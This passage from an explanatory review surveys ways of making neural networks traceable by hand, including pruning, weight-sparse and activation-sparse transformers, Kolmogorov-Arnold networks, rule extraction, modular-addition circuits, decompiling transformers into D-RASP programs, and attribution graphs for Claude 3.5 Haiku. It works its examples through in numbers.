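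The clearer graph showed that the score for the digit 2 was the same for every image, −2.39. Adding the same amount to all ten scores never changes which is largest, so a network can keep one score fixed and adjust the other nine around it. This network recognises a 2 only by ruling out the other digits, and answers "2" when no other score is above −2.39. The graph therefore has no edges to follow to find which strokes make an image a 2.

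The pictures also suggested how the network distinguishes a 7 from a 1. Ink near the bottom edge of the image counts strongly against a 1, although both digits have a downward stroke. A likely reason is that the images in this dataset are centred on each digit's centre of mass. A 7 has most of its ink at the top, so centring moves the bottom of its stroke lower than that of a 1. The network would then be relying on how the images were prepared, which nobody could tell from its accuracy alone.

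The experimenters used the same method to prune a network that balances a pole on a cart. The pruned graph had no edges from the cart's velocity, one of the four inputs, and the network still achieved the maximum score. This finding is easy to state and check because an input with no edges cannot affect the output.

The method failed on a convolutional network, which applies the same small set of weights at every position in the image. Pruning the network to 187 weights cut its accuracy to 80%, but the graph for a single output still had 1,659 nodes. A 3-by-3 filter fits into a 28-by-28 image at 676 positions, so one weight in the first layer can be used in up to 676 multiplications. As with the shared weights in the small adding networks, the number of parameters is a poor indicator of the size of the graph.

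### Training a transformer with few connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI kept most weights at zero during training. They presented the paper at ICML, a major machine-learning conference, in 2026. Pruning after training, by contrast, has to start from whatever a dense network has learned. Their models are transformers trained on Python code, and Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim's labels for single weights come partly from a model of this kind.

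After every training step, the method keeps the same fraction of weights in each table, choosing the largest, and sets the rest to zero. Training begins with a dense network and gradually lowers this fraction, in most cases over the first half of the run. A weight set to zero can become nonzero again if its next update is large enough. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Activations are also mildly sparse, with one in four values nonzero at each place where the network limits them.

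One table in the models is left dense on purpose. It adds an amount to the logits that depends only on the latest token. With a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens, the table has about 4.2 million entries, but each has an obvious meaning, which is how much one token raises or lowers the score of another as the next token. Without this table, the network would have to use some of its few connections to memorise common pairs of tokens.

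Gao and colleagues wrote 20 small tasks to test whether the sparse models were easier to read. Each task is a choice between two ways of continuing a piece of code. In one, the model has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In another, it has to follow a variable with `.add` if the variable holds a set, or with `+=` if it holds a string.

For each task, the researchers searched for the smallest circuit that could still do it. A node is one neuron, one channel inside an attention head, or one read from or write to a residual channel, and an edge is one nonzero weight. Each node had an on/off switch. Turning a node off ablated it, replacing its value with its average over the training data. An optimiser adjusted the switches to minimise a combination of the task error and the number of nodes still on.

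Ordinary training cannot adjust an on/off switch, because a tiny change to its setting usually has no effect. Gao and colleagues therefore used the hard switch when running the model, but treated it as a smooth curve when calculating how to change its setting. They aimed for a loss of 0.15, which roughly corresponds to giving the right continuation a probability of 86%.

At equal loss on the training data, the circuits in sparse models had about one-sixteenth as many edges as those in dense models. Turning off only the nodes in a circuit severely damaged performance on the task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that freezing nodes at their average is a weak test of faithfulness, and their results were criticized in a later replication.

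### Closing a quotation

The circuit for closing a string has 12 nodes and 9 edges. The opening token is a bracket and a quotation mark, either `("` or `('`, and the model has to end the string with the matching closing token.

OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes the parts of this circuit as five residual channels, two neurons in the first MLP layer, and two channels in one attention head of a later layer. (The count of 12 is higher partly because Gao and colleagues treat reading from a residual channel and writing to it as separate nodes.) The first neuron is positive for both kinds of quotation mark and near zero for other tokens. The second is positive for a double quotation mark and negative for a single one. The attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening token and the second to work out which kind it was:

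| Named quantity | String opened with `("` | String opened with `('` |
|---|---|---|
| Quote detector, at the opening token | positive | positive |
| Quote type, at the opening token | positive | negative |
| Position that the last token attends to | the opening token | the opening token |
| Value that the head copies to the last token | positive | negative |
| Prediction | `")` | `')` |

Suppose the string so far has ten tokens, and in the attention step the opening token scores 8 and the other nine score 0. Softmax then gives the opening token e⁸/(e⁸ + 9), or 99.7% of the attention. If the quote type is 1 for a double quotation mark, −1 for a single one, and 0 for all other tokens, the last position receives 0.997 or −0.997, so the words inside the string have almost no effect on the result.

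In this account, the last token's query is always the same, so it doesn't need its own node. Gao and colleagues checked this by holding the query constant across all the training data. The loss rose by 0.000026 per token, compared with 0.000147 when they set the query to zero. A constant can therefore replace most, but not quite all, of what the query does.

The two neurons and two attention channels have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them. The other 32 matter only on other text, if at all. Only some of the nodes keep the same meaning throughout the training data, so the names in the table are reliable for this task but not for everything the model does.

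### Counting brackets by averaging

A second circuit closes a list with `]` or `]]`, depending on whether the list is inside another list. In its simplest form, it has 7 nodes and 4 edges.

The circuit begins with a value that is high at every opening bracket. An attention head in layer 2 attends equally to all tokens so far, so it computes the average of this value and writes it to one residual channel. Gao and colleagues call this average the list depth. A head in layer 4 then adds a signal for `]]` if the list depth is above a threshold, and almost nothing otherwise.

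The threshold comes from an attention sink, a learned constant in the denominator of the softmax. When all the scores are far below the constant's level, the constant absorbs nearly all the attention and the head outputs almost nothing, but it has little effect when the scores are far above that level.

An average of the brackets is not the same as a count, because it also depends on the number of tokens. Suppose the detector is 1 at an opening bracket and 0 elsewhere, and the threshold is 0.15 (both figures are invented for illustration):

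| Text so far | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | `]`, correct |
| Nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | `]]`, correct |
| Longer nested list | 2 | 20 | 0.10 | `]`, wrong |
| Simple list after a comment with two stray brackets | 3 | 15 | 0.20 | `]]`, wrong |

Gao and colleagues predicted two mistakes from the circuit and then found them in the unpruned model. On long nested lists, the model stopped predicting `]]` as the list depth fell. An unmatched bracket in a comment could make it close a simple list with `]]`. The long-list mistake also occurred in dense models of similar ability, in which nobody had traced a circuit.

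The successful prediction that the model would have trouble with long lists is better evidence for the circuit than the circuit's accuracy on its original task. The prediction came from the formula, which divides by the number of tokens. Someone who had only the label "list depth" would have had no reason to expect this trouble.

However, this circuit is small partly because Gao and colleagues simplified it by hand. They left out 11 attention channels and 48 neurons that seemed only to amplify existing signals, and rescaled two nodes to compensate. They warn that this kind of step can hide superposition, although they consider it harmless here. The six channels in the simplified circuit have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and the parts they left out have another 1,217. Gao and colleagues doubt that anyone could have found this circuit without examples of the task to guide the search.

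The researchers chose tasks that looked simple, and each circuit took about one researcher-day to interpret. They could only partly explain the circuit for the third task, a version of the `.add` or `+=` task in which the variable is always called `current`. One attention head copies the variable's name to the place where the program creates the set or string, and a later head uses the name to find that place and copy the type.

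### What the missing connections cost

Removing weights makes a model worse at predicting text. Gao and colleagues plotted each model's training loss against the average size of its circuits, where lower is better for both. At a fixed width, models with fewer nonzero weights had smaller circuits but higher loss. The only way to improve both was to make the model wider while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same.

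A wider network can be easier to trace on a given task, even though a drawing of the whole network would have more nodes. It has more possible places for each connection to form during training, and when the same number of edges is spread over more neurons and channels, each node has fewer edges.

Longer training didn't have the same effect. It lowered the loss but generally made the circuits larger.

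Sparser weights also don't make the nodes' values simpler. Gao and colleagues tried replacing each node's value with one of two fixed levels, which would make it a yes-or-no answer. The results were noisy, but for a given width, this replacement tended to do less harm to models with more nonzero weights. One node in a bracket circuit needs three levels, for text outside a list, inside a list and inside a nested list. Removing edges can therefore leave fewer values to follow but make it more necessary to describe each one with a formula, not just a label.

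The largest drawback is the amount of computation required. Gao and colleagues estimate that their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much as dense models of the same ability, both to train and to run. Graphics processors are fast at multiplying full blocks of numbers. On the H100, a common chip, the circuits that do this can perform about 16 times as many operations per second as all the others combined, but they are of little use when the nonzero weights are scattered. The training method also keeps gradients for all the weights that are currently zero, and many neurons end up permanently inactive.

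Gao and colleagues struggled to scale sparse models beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters while keeping the circuits readable. They don't expect sparse models ever to match the efficiency of dense ones, so they also began training sparse models alongside existing dense models, with "bridges" that translate between the two. Even if sparse models needed less compute, complex behaviour would probably still require very large circuits at this level of detail, and Gao and colleagues suggest that people may need automated tools to read them.

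### Limiting the active neurons instead

Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, kept the weights dense and limited how many neurons could be active. They trained small language models on simple children's stories. Their main model has five layers, each with 8,192 neurons in its MLP. For each token, each layer keeps the eight highest neuron values and sets the rest to zero. Because so few neurons can be active at once, each one has to specialise.

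To measure how well the neurons could be labelled, they had a language model read the passages on which a neuron was most active and write a description. The language model then used only that description to guess, for 20 new passages, whether the neuron was active. Over 100 randomly chosen neurons per model, the average accuracy was:

| Model | Neurons per layer | Accuracy of the guesses |
|---|---|---|
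| Sparse Transformer, 8 active neurons | 8,192 | 0.866 |
| Dense, same width | 8,192 | 0.667 |
| Dense, same loss | 1,024 | 0.605 |
| Random guessing | – | 0.500 |

The comparison at equal width shows that most of the gain comes from limiting how many neurons are active, not from having more neurons. One neuron in the sparse model is active on loud noises, and another is active on the moral at the end of a story.

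The test of these labels measures only whether they predict when a neuron is active, not how strongly. A person also cannot find the eight active neurons by hand. Each neuron takes input from 256 residual channels, so computing the weighted sums for all 8,192 neurons in one layer takes about 2.1 million multiplications per token. If a computer lists the active neurons, the person can ignore the others, but each active neuron still has a weight for each of the 256 channels.

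Korznikov and colleagues also looked for the neurons behind individual predictions. For the prompt "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model gives "eat" a probability of 98%. It kept about 96% of that probability with all but 11 neurons set to zero. Some of the 11 respond to single words in the prompt, one represents hunger, and those in the later layers promote "eat" and other verbs. Forcing the hunger neuron to a strongly negative value made "eat" much less likely and unrelated verbs such as "spin" more likely.

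They repeated the search for 15 more prompts. In 15 of the 16 cases, 50 neurons or fewer were enough to keep at least 95% of the original probability, and the median was 12. But these graphs are much less complete than Gao and colleagues' circuits of similar size. The nodes are only MLP neurons. The attention heads still run but don't appear in the graph, so nobody could calculate the probability of "eat" from the 11 neurons alone. An edge means that one neuron influences another, not that a single weight connects them.

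A small circuit may also be only one of several ways the network reaches the same answer. For a prompt that ends in "mirror", three neurons were enough to keep 96% of the probability. When Korznikov and colleagues removed only those three, the model still kept 90% of it. Someone who traced only the three neurons would have a sufficient explanation but would be wrong to think the prediction depends on them.

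The study's 35 models differ only in their width and in the number of active neurons allowed. Let M be the number of neurons per layer divided by 256, and K the number allowed to be active. The loss on new text approximately follows

$$L(M,K) = 1.696 \cdot M^{-0.038} \cdot K^{-0.015}$$

For the main model, with M = 32 and K = 8, the formula gives a loss of 1.44, and the actual loss was 1.466. Both exponents are small, but the one for width is larger. Reducing the number of active neurons from 64 to 8 raises the loss by about 3%, and making the layer about 2.3 times as wide cancels the increase, since 8^(0.015/0.038) ≈ 2.3.

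Korznikov and colleagues take this to suggest that larger models could have very few active neurons without losing much ability. But the formula comes from five-layer models trained on children's stories. Width also causes problems, since 23% of neurons were almost never active in a model with 16,384 neurons per layer and eight active, compared with 3.5% in the main model. Gao and colleagues found that a mild limit on active values helped their weight-sparse models, but a strict one gave a worse combination of loss and circuit size. The two results are compatible because Korznikov and colleagues measured how easily neurons can be labelled, while Gao and colleagues measured how many edges a circuit has.

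Korznikov and colleagues also used the sparse model to study superposition. They trained a dense layer of 1,024 neurons to imitate one of the sparse layers, which has eight times as many. Each dense neuron combined the roles of about 150 sparse ones. One dense neuron responded to a mixture of body parts, verbs after "they" and expressions of time. This fits Elhage and colleagues' conjecture that dense networks imitate larger, sparser ones. However, the larger network in this experiment existed from the start, and it remains unknown whether an ordinary dense network has such a counterpart.

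### Putting curves on the edges

Another way to need fewer edges is to let each edge do more. In a Kolmogorov-Arnold network, or KAN, an edge holds a curve that the network learns, in place of a single weight, and a node just adds up what arrives. The design takes its name from a theorem about continuous functions of several variables, which *An Interpretable AI Framework to Disentangle Self-Interacting and Cold Dark Matter* (2025) gives for any number of inputs. With two inputs, x and y, every such function is a sum of five terms:

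$$f(x,y) = \sum_{i=1}^{5} g_i\big(a_i(x) + b_i(y)\big)$$

Every g, a and b is a function of one variable, so a person can draw it as a curve. *A Practitioner's Guide to Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2025) describes the theorem as loosely linked to today's networks, which can have many layers.

A KAN can compute x·y exactly for all numbers with two intermediate nodes, x + y and x − y. The edges from these nodes to the output apply the functions z²/4 and −z²/4, and the output node adds the results. For x = 3 and y = 5, the intermediate values are 8 and −2, the edges give 16 and −1, and the output is 15. The whole graph has 5 nodes and 6 edges. A ReLU network can only approximate the product, because the function it computes is made of straight pieces.

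But curves don't make a graph sparse. According to a chapter in *Singularity Formation* (2026) by one of the developers of KANs, interpretability was the original motivation for these networks, but they are fully connected and need special training techniques to become interpretable. A person also has to replace each curve with a formula before calculating by hand. In the dark-matter study of galaxy clusters, the formula fitted to each active node explained more than 99% of the variance.

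Tests on other problems are less encouraging. *Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks Applied to Materials Property Prediction* (2026) found that standard two-layer KANs were on average less accurate than random forests, a common method that combines many decision trees. Small KANs did yield readable formulas for how steel in nuclear reactors becomes brittle, but this result comes from a single dataset. The *Practitioner's Guide* notes that, for networks that solve equations from physics, studies designed to compare KANs fairly with ordinary MLPs often have conflicting results.

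Language models with KANs have far more curves than a person could read. *Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks for Small Language Models* (Alves, 2026) examines a six-layer model that has KANs in place of its MLP layers, with only about 10 million parameters but 884,736 curves. Almost 88% of the curves are clearly not straight lines, so single weights could not replace them, and only 0.4% are inactive. Alves could remove the least active 20 to 25% with almost no increase in loss, but that still leaves more than 660,000. An ordinary MLP could be pruned about as much, and the KANs showed no consistent advantage on language benchmarks.

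## Extracting a readable graph or program from an ordinary trained network

Most trained networks are dense, and their intermediate quantities have no names. To trace one, a person first has to derive a smaller graph or a program from its weights or its behaviour. The result may describe the original network, an altered version of it, or a substitute that imitates it, and it may hold for every input or only for one.

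### Rules from weights

Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, started with rules about DNA from the biological literature. They built a network with a neuron for each conclusion in the rules, trained it on examples, and then extracted a corrected set of rules. Their method assumes that training leaves the neurons' meanings roughly unchanged. It also assumes that every neuron's value is close to 0 or 1, so a neuron is active when the weights from its active inputs add up to more than a threshold.

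The M-of-N method is named after rules of the form "if M of these N conditions are true". It sorts a neuron's incoming weights into groups of similar size, sets each weight to its group's average, and deletes the groups that never affect whether the neuron is active. It then retrains the thresholds with the weights fixed and writes each neuron as a rule.

In one of their examples, a neuron has seven incoming weights, three of about 6.1 and four of about 1.1. Suppose the threshold is 11. If at least two of the three heavy inputs are on, the sum is at least 12.2 and the neuron is active. If fewer than two are on, the sum is at most 6.1 + 4 × 1.1 = 10.5 and the neuron is inactive. The four light inputs never change the result, so the rule is "2 of these 3". Ordinary if-then rules would need one rule for each pair of heavy inputs, which is three rules here, but "5 of these 10" would need 252.

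One of the tasks was to recognise promoters, short DNA sequences that start the expression of a gene. The original rules recognised none of the promoters in the data. The trained network had about 3,000 connections, and the rules extracted from such networks gave the same answer as the network on 99% of the training examples, and on 93% in a second DNA task. But on the examples that the network got wrong, the rules matched its answer only 10% of the time in the first task and 31% in the second. The rules are therefore a poor guide to the network's mistakes, which is a risk with any graph of an altered network. M-of-N alters the network a good deal by averaging weights, deleting connections and moving thresholds, but in return it gives rules that apply to every input.

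Craven and Shavlik's TREPAN, from the mid-1990s, extracts a decision tree from a trained network without using its weights. It runs the network on many inputs, some of them artificial, and grows a tree that gives the same answers. This works for any classifier, but the tree need not share any intermediate steps with the network. For example, a tree needs only one test, whether x₁ exceeds x₀, to match the two-neuron network that picks the smaller of two numbers.

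### The algorithm for modular addition

In 2023 Nanda and colleagues worked out by hand how a one-layer transformer had learned to do modular addition without being given an algorithm. The network takes two whole numbers, a and b, and outputs the remainder when a + b is divided by a fixed number p. With p = 12, this is addition on a clock face, so 9 + 5 = 2.

The named quantities are sines and cosines. The network places each number on a circle, as *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) explains in its summary of the method. The number a becomes the point (cos wa, sin wa), where w = 2πk/p and the whole number k sets how many times the numbers from 0 to p − 1 go round the circle. The network then adds the two angles by multiplying and adding these values:

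$$\cos w(a+b) = \cos wa\,\cos wb - \sin wa\,\sin wb$$
$$\sin w(a+b) = \sin wa\,\cos wb + \cos wa\,\sin wb$$

With p = 12 and k = 1, each step of 1 is 30 degrees. The number 9 is at 270 degrees, the point (0, −1), and 5 is at 150 degrees, the point (−0.87, 0.5). The formulas give (0.5, 0.87), the point at 60 degrees, which is the number 2. The logit for each possible answer c is cos w(a + b − c), which reaches its maximum of 1 at the right answer.

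A single circle gives neighbouring answers similar logits. In the example, the correct answer, 2, gets a logit of 1, and the answer 3 gets 0.87. The network therefore uses several circles with different values of k and adds up their logits. Adding a second circle with k = 5 brings the total logit to 2 for the correct answer and 0 for the answer 3. The highest-scoring wrong answers are then 0 and 4, each with a total of 1. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) compares the method to several clocks running at different speeds.

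This account covers all inputs to the original network, but other networks trained on the same task can work differently. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong et al., 2023) calls the method Nanda found the "clock" and describes a transformer that uses another, the "pizza". A pizza network averages the points for a and b instead of multiplying their coordinates. On a clock face, the midpoint between 9 and 5 lies in the direction of 7, and doubling the angle gives 14, which is the same position as 2. The midpoint between 11 and 1 lies in the direction of 12, and doubling that angle gives 0, which is also correct.

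The two methods differ in their logits. The pizza's logit for one circle is

$$\left|\cos\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\,\cos w(a+b-c)$$

The extra factor is the distance of the midpoint from the centre. It is 0.5 for 9 and 5, but 0 for 9 and 3, which are opposite each other, so this circle provides no information about the answer for 9 and 3. The clock method doesn't have this problem. Someone who knew only that a network represents numbers on circles could not tell which pairs it would handle poorly.

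Zhong and colleagues listed the MLP layer's outputs for every input, which established that the layer doubles the angle but not how. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) showed that the layer performs numerical integration, in which each neuron contributes one term to a sum that approximates an integral. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argued that clocks and pizzas are two versions of a single, more abstract method. In a pizza network with p = 59, neurons on the circle with k = 15 that respond strongly to a number also respond to the numbers 4 above and 4 below it, because 59/15 ≈ 3.93. Each circle thus favours a set of roughly evenly spaced answers, and the right answer is the one in every set. The two descriptions are compatible, but only the more detailed one gives the numbers a person needs for a trace.

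### Translating a transformer into a program

The analysis of modular addition took a lot of human insight. Huang and colleagues automated most of the work for small transformers in a February 2026 paper, which they presented at ICML that year. Their method produces a program in D-RASP, a dialect of the RASP language whose *aggregate* operation uses softmax, as a real attention head does.

In D-RASP, the entries of a variable usually have an obvious meaning. The two starting variables are *token* and *pos*. At each place in the sequence, *token* holds a list with one entry for every token in the vocabulary, which is 1 for the token at that place and 0 for all others. The variable *pos* does the same for positions. Other variables come from *select*, *aggregate* and elementwise operations, as in RASP. However, *select* uses a table of numbers to give each pair of places a score instead of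 a yes or no, and *aggregate* uses these scores to weight its average over the places so far. Another operation, *project*, multiplies a variable by a table to produce logits.

To translate a network, Huang and colleagues multiply its weight tables until the residual channels disappear, much as in the path expansion of a transformer. For instance, the first layer's attention depends partly on how well each token matches each position. Four tables determine this match: one that turns tokens into vectors, one for queries, one for keys, and one that turns positions into vectors. Multiplying them gives one table with a row for every token and a column for every position. Because this table has no residual channels, a network with 256 of them can have the same program as one with 16.

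Layer normalisation makes extraction harder because it divides each vector by a measure of its spread, which changes with the input. Huang and colleagues replace this division with multiplication by constants, trained to change the outputs as little as possible. They prove that if the replacement does not change the outputs, the resulting program computes exactly the same function as the transformer.

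The exact program is far too long to read unless the network is very small. A transformer with one layer and one head gives 13 lines, but the length grows exponentially with depth because each path through the heads gets its own variable. For finding the most frequent character in a string, a one-layer network with four heads gave 56 lines, and a four-layer network with four heads per layer gave 16,201,616.

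### Making the program short

To shorten the program, Huang and colleagues attach an adjustable gate to each input of each operation. Training closes as many gates as possible while keeping the output probabilities close to the original network's, and constants replace the removed inputs. Because 16 million lines are too many to handle separately, the method first prunes whole groups of lines and writes out only what remains. Both programs for finding the most frequent character shrank to the same three lines, which average *token* over the whole string and use the result as the logits. For the string "abbab", the average is 0.4 for a and 0.6 for b, so the answer is b.

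The next step is to replace learned parts with simple ones from a library. A learned attention table might be close to one that has a 1 where the key and query tokens are the same and a 0 elsewhere, which the library writes as `k == q`. An MLP might do little more than find the largest entry in a list and set all others to zero. If nothing in the library fits an attention table, the method searches for a table with few nonzero entries, all whole numbers. If nothing fits an MLP, a person has to work out its role from sample inputs and outputs.

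A shortened program counts as a success if its match accuracy is at least 90%. Match accuracy is the share of inputs on which the program makes the same prediction as the original network at every position that counted in training. The program is compared with the network's predictions, not the correct answers, so correcting one of the network's mistakes counts as a mismatch.

### A program that copies a word

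One extracted program copies a string in which no token occurs twice. In simplified notation, its logic is:

```
previous = aggregate(select(k=pos, q=pos, k == q-1), token)
next     = aggregate(select(k=previous, q=token, k == q), token)
logits   = next + a constant that favours the end marker
```

The first line gives every place the token just before it. The second finds the place whose *previous* equals the latest token and reads the token there. Suppose the input is a start marker, then c, a, t and a separator. The values of *previous* at the three letters are the start marker, c and a. The program then writes one token at a time:

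| Latest token | Place that *select* finds | Output |
|---|---|---|
| separator | the letter after the start marker | c |
| c | the letter after c | a |
| a | the letter after a | t |
| t | no further letter | end marker |

The separator needs a special rule that makes it match the start marker. Everything else works the same way for three letters or a hundred. A circuit with a node for each position would need connections from every position where the next letter could be, and a different graph for each length.

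The program also shows why the task excludes repeated tokens. In "keep", the first e is followed by another e and the second by p, so after the first e the second line would return half e and half p. Transformers that learned to copy strings with repeated letters but no repeated pairs gave different programs, one of which tracks three consecutive tokens.

Another program checks nested brackets up to four deep. Like the bracket circuit in Gao and colleagues' sparse model, it averages over all tokens so far, but it does not break down on long inputs. The sparse model compares its average with a fixed threshold, and the average shrinks as the text grows. The extracted program allows another opening bracket only if

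$$\text{share of opening} - \text{share of closing} < 4 \times \text{share of start markers}$$

Every input has exactly one start marker, so the marker's share shrinks at the same rate as the others. After four opening brackets, the shares of opening brackets, closing brackets and the start marker are 4/5, 0 and 1/5. The difference between the first two equals four times the marker's share, so a fifth opening bracket is not allowed. After three closing brackets, the shares are 4/8, 3/8 and 1/8. The difference is now 1/8, well below four times the marker's share, which is 4/8.

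### How often decompilation works

Huang and colleagues trained transformers on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of up to 150. For each task, they tried many architectures and training settings and kept at least the network that did best on long inputs. They extracted each program using inputs of up to 150 tokens.

| Tasks | Number | At least 90% correct on lengths 101–150 | Of these, decompiled | Of the rest, decompiled |
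|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic (such as sorting and copying) | 11 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Formal languages (such as nested brackets) | 17 | 14 | 9 | 0 |

In the five languages where the method failed on a network that handled long inputs, the network relied on the changing divisor in layer normalisation.

Huang and colleagues take the results as support for an existing conjecture that transformers handle longer inputs on tasks that a short RASP program can solve. A short program uses relations like "the token before this one", which work at any length. A network can also get every short input right with a collection of rules that depend on length or position, in which case it would have no short program to extract.

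A simpler possible explanation is that a network that fails on long inputs behaves erratically there, and a program would have to match its errors up to length 150. To test this, Huang and colleagues took six networks that were nearly perfect up to length 50 but poor beyond it, and required a match only up to length 50. Three could then be decompiled. For the other three, match accuracy fell to near zero as soon as layer normalisation was made linear, although the original networks got almost every answer right at these lengths. Erratic behaviour on long inputs therefore explains some of the failures but not all.

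The link between handling long inputs and being decompilable into a short program is also imperfect. For each of the eight algorithmic tasks that had worked, Huang and colleagues trained ten networks with different random starting weights. On one task, two networks could be decompiled although none of the ten handled long inputs, while on another, all ten handled long inputs but only seven could be decompiled. The starting weights also mattered a great deal. On a task that involves counting from one number to another, only one network in ten succeeded at either.

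When extraction worked, the programs were often more alike than the pruned graphs. Ten networks trained on the most-frequent-character task had seven different pruned graphs but all yielded the same program, because a program does not record which layer or head performs a step. Someone who compared only the graphs could wrongly conclude that the networks used seven different algorithms.

Apart from the changes to layer normalisation and the simplified parts, a D-RASP program describes the original network on all inputs of the task within the tested lengths. However, the networks have at most four layers, and each performs only one task. Huang and colleagues think a whole language model is unlikely to have a short program, though parts of one might. The copying program has the same structure as an induction head, a mechanism that researchers have found in real language models.

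### Substituting learned features for neurons

For language models, researchers usually replace the parts that are hardest to read. *Transcoders find interpretable LLM feature circuits*, from 2024, replaced dense MLP layers with transcoders, which are wider layers that imitate an MLP's output with only a few neurons active at a time. The transcoder's neurons are called features because they often respond to something people can name. The largest model in the paper had 1.4 billion parameters.

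In March 2025, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, extended the idea to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then one of Anthropic's commercial models. Each feature in their version reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer's MLP and all later ones. Training minimises

$$\sum_{\ell}\lVert \hat y^{\ell}-y^{\ell}\rVert^2 + \text{penalty for active features}$$

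where yˡ is the output of the original MLP in layer ℓ and ŷˡ is the imitation. The largest version for Haiku had 30 million features.

The features imitate the MLPs imperfectly. In a smaller 18-layer model, replacing all the MLPs with features left the most likely next token unchanged on only 50% of test prompts, all of which the original model got right with less than 80% confidence. To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore calculate the difference between each MLP's real output and the features' imitation of it, and add that difference to the graph as an error node. They also freeze the attention proportions and the divisors in layer normalisation at their values for that prompt. The outputs then match the original model's exactly.

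They call the result an attribution graph. Its nodes are the active features, the tokens of the prompt, the error nodes and the output logits. The edge from feature s to feature t has the value

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

where a is the value of s on this prompt and w is the combined weight of all direct routes to t. The incoming edges of a feature add up to its value before the activation threshold. With incoming edges of 2, 0.5 and −0.3, for example, the sum is 2.2, and a person can check it by addition.

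An error node has a value but no incoming edges, so a trace stops when it reaches one. Because attention is frozen, the graph also shows what information moved from one token to another but not why it moved. For example, when the model completes an acronym for "The National Digital Analytics Group", the word "National" has hardly any influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it matters mainly by directing attention. Gao and colleagues mention a later method that also traces attention scores, but note that the resulting circuits are usually not simple.

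The graph for even a short prompt can have millions of edges. Pruning removes about nine in ten nodes and loses about 20% of the explained behaviour, but hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges remain. Researchers group similar features by hand to get a diagram that fits on a page.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

The grouped graph for "36+59=" has two main kinds of path. One kind computes the last digit. Its features for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" lead to a feature for that pair of digits, which leads to "the sum ends in 5". The other kind estimates the size of the sum, about 92, and together the two kinds favour 95.

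The feature for the pair of digits is necessary because of how neurons add their inputs. Suppose a single feature tried to detect "the sum is 5" directly from the two numbers, with contribution f from the first and g from the second, and became active above zero. It would have to be active for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3:

$$f(1)+g(4)>0 \quad\text{and}\quad f(2)+g(3)>0$$

Adding these and regrouping gives [f(1) + g(3)] + [f(2) + g(4)] > 0. At least one bracket must be positive, so the feature would also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, whose sums are not 5. The model therefore needs an intermediate step that recognises particular pairs.

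To test the graph, Ameisen and colleagues changed features inside the original model. When they reversed the sign of the features for "ends in 6", the model answered 98. This fits the graph, because the estimate of the sum's size was intact and 9 + 9 ends in 8. By the same reasoning, reversing "ends in 9" should give 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91. The graph had identified the right part of the calculation but did not predict the exact result.

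An attribution graph describes a substitute for the original network, corrected to match it on one prompt, so a researcher has to build another graph for another sum. The weights between features are the same for all prompts, but many large ones have no effect because they connect features that are never active together. Ameisen and colleagues reduced this interference by taking into account how often features are active together, but did not eliminate it. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features, reports replications and extensions of the method by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode. *Circuit-Tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) presents a software library for building such graphs.

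### Bridges to a sparse model

A transcoder's features are active only occasionally, but each can have many weights. Gao and colleagues tried a substitute whose weights are also sparse. They trained a weight-sparse transformer alongside an existing dense one, with a bridge before every attention and MLP layer that translates values between the two models in both directions. During training, they ran hybrids that switch from one model to the other partway through, and adjusted the sparse model until the hybrids' predictions were close to the dense model's. This makes the two models' information more likely to match at every layer, as well as their final predictions.

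The researchers tested the correspondence between sparse and dense models using two four-layer sparse models, each connected by a bridge to the same four-layer dense model. In the first sparse model, they found a channel that records whether a string began with a single or a double quotation mark. They gave the dense model a string that began with a double quotation mark, set the sparse channel to its usual value for a single one, and used the bridge to translate that change back into the dense model. The dense model's probability of closing the string with a single quotation mark rose steeply. The second test used a channel that distinguishes lines like `while True`, which need a colon, from lines like `return True`, which don't. Changing this channel also had the expected effect, but it was weaker than in the first test.

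The graph in this method describes the sparse substitute. Its weights are the same for every input, although Gao and colleagues extracted circuits only for particular tasks. The two tests show that a named quantity in the substitute has some counterpart in the dense model, but they don't show that the dense model computes it through the same steps.

### Splitting the weights into sparse factors

Training a substitute takes a lot of data and computation. In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (August 2026), Yan, Huang and colleagues proposed working on the existing weights instead. They approximate a dense table of weights, W, by the product of two sparse tables, A and B. This adds a row of intermediate nodes, each connected to a few inputs and a few outputs.

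Extra nodes can save edges when outputs share a calculation. If ten outputs all need the sum of the same ten inputs, a direct graph has 100 edges. With one intermediate node to hold the sum, it has 20. Real weight tables rarely divide so neatly, so Yan and colleagues fix the number of nonzero entries and minimise the error on a sample of values h that the model actually produces:

$$\text{average of } \lVert hW - hAB\rVert^2$$

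This allows larger errors for inputs that rarely occur. A variant uses no data and makes AB as close as possible to W.

To find a circuit, they rank the intermediate nodes by their effect on a task, keep the highest-ranked ones, and set the rest to their average values. They compared circuits on models from GPT-2 Small to Qwen3.5-27B after replacing a single MLP weight table. Their circuits generally needed fewer edges than transcoder circuits to preserve the same share of task performance when the two replacements predicted text equally well. Fitting the factors took less than 1% of the data that transcoders needed. They also replaced all 48 attention and MLP weight tables in GPT-2 Small at once, but had to retrain the nonzero entries because small errors built up across layers.

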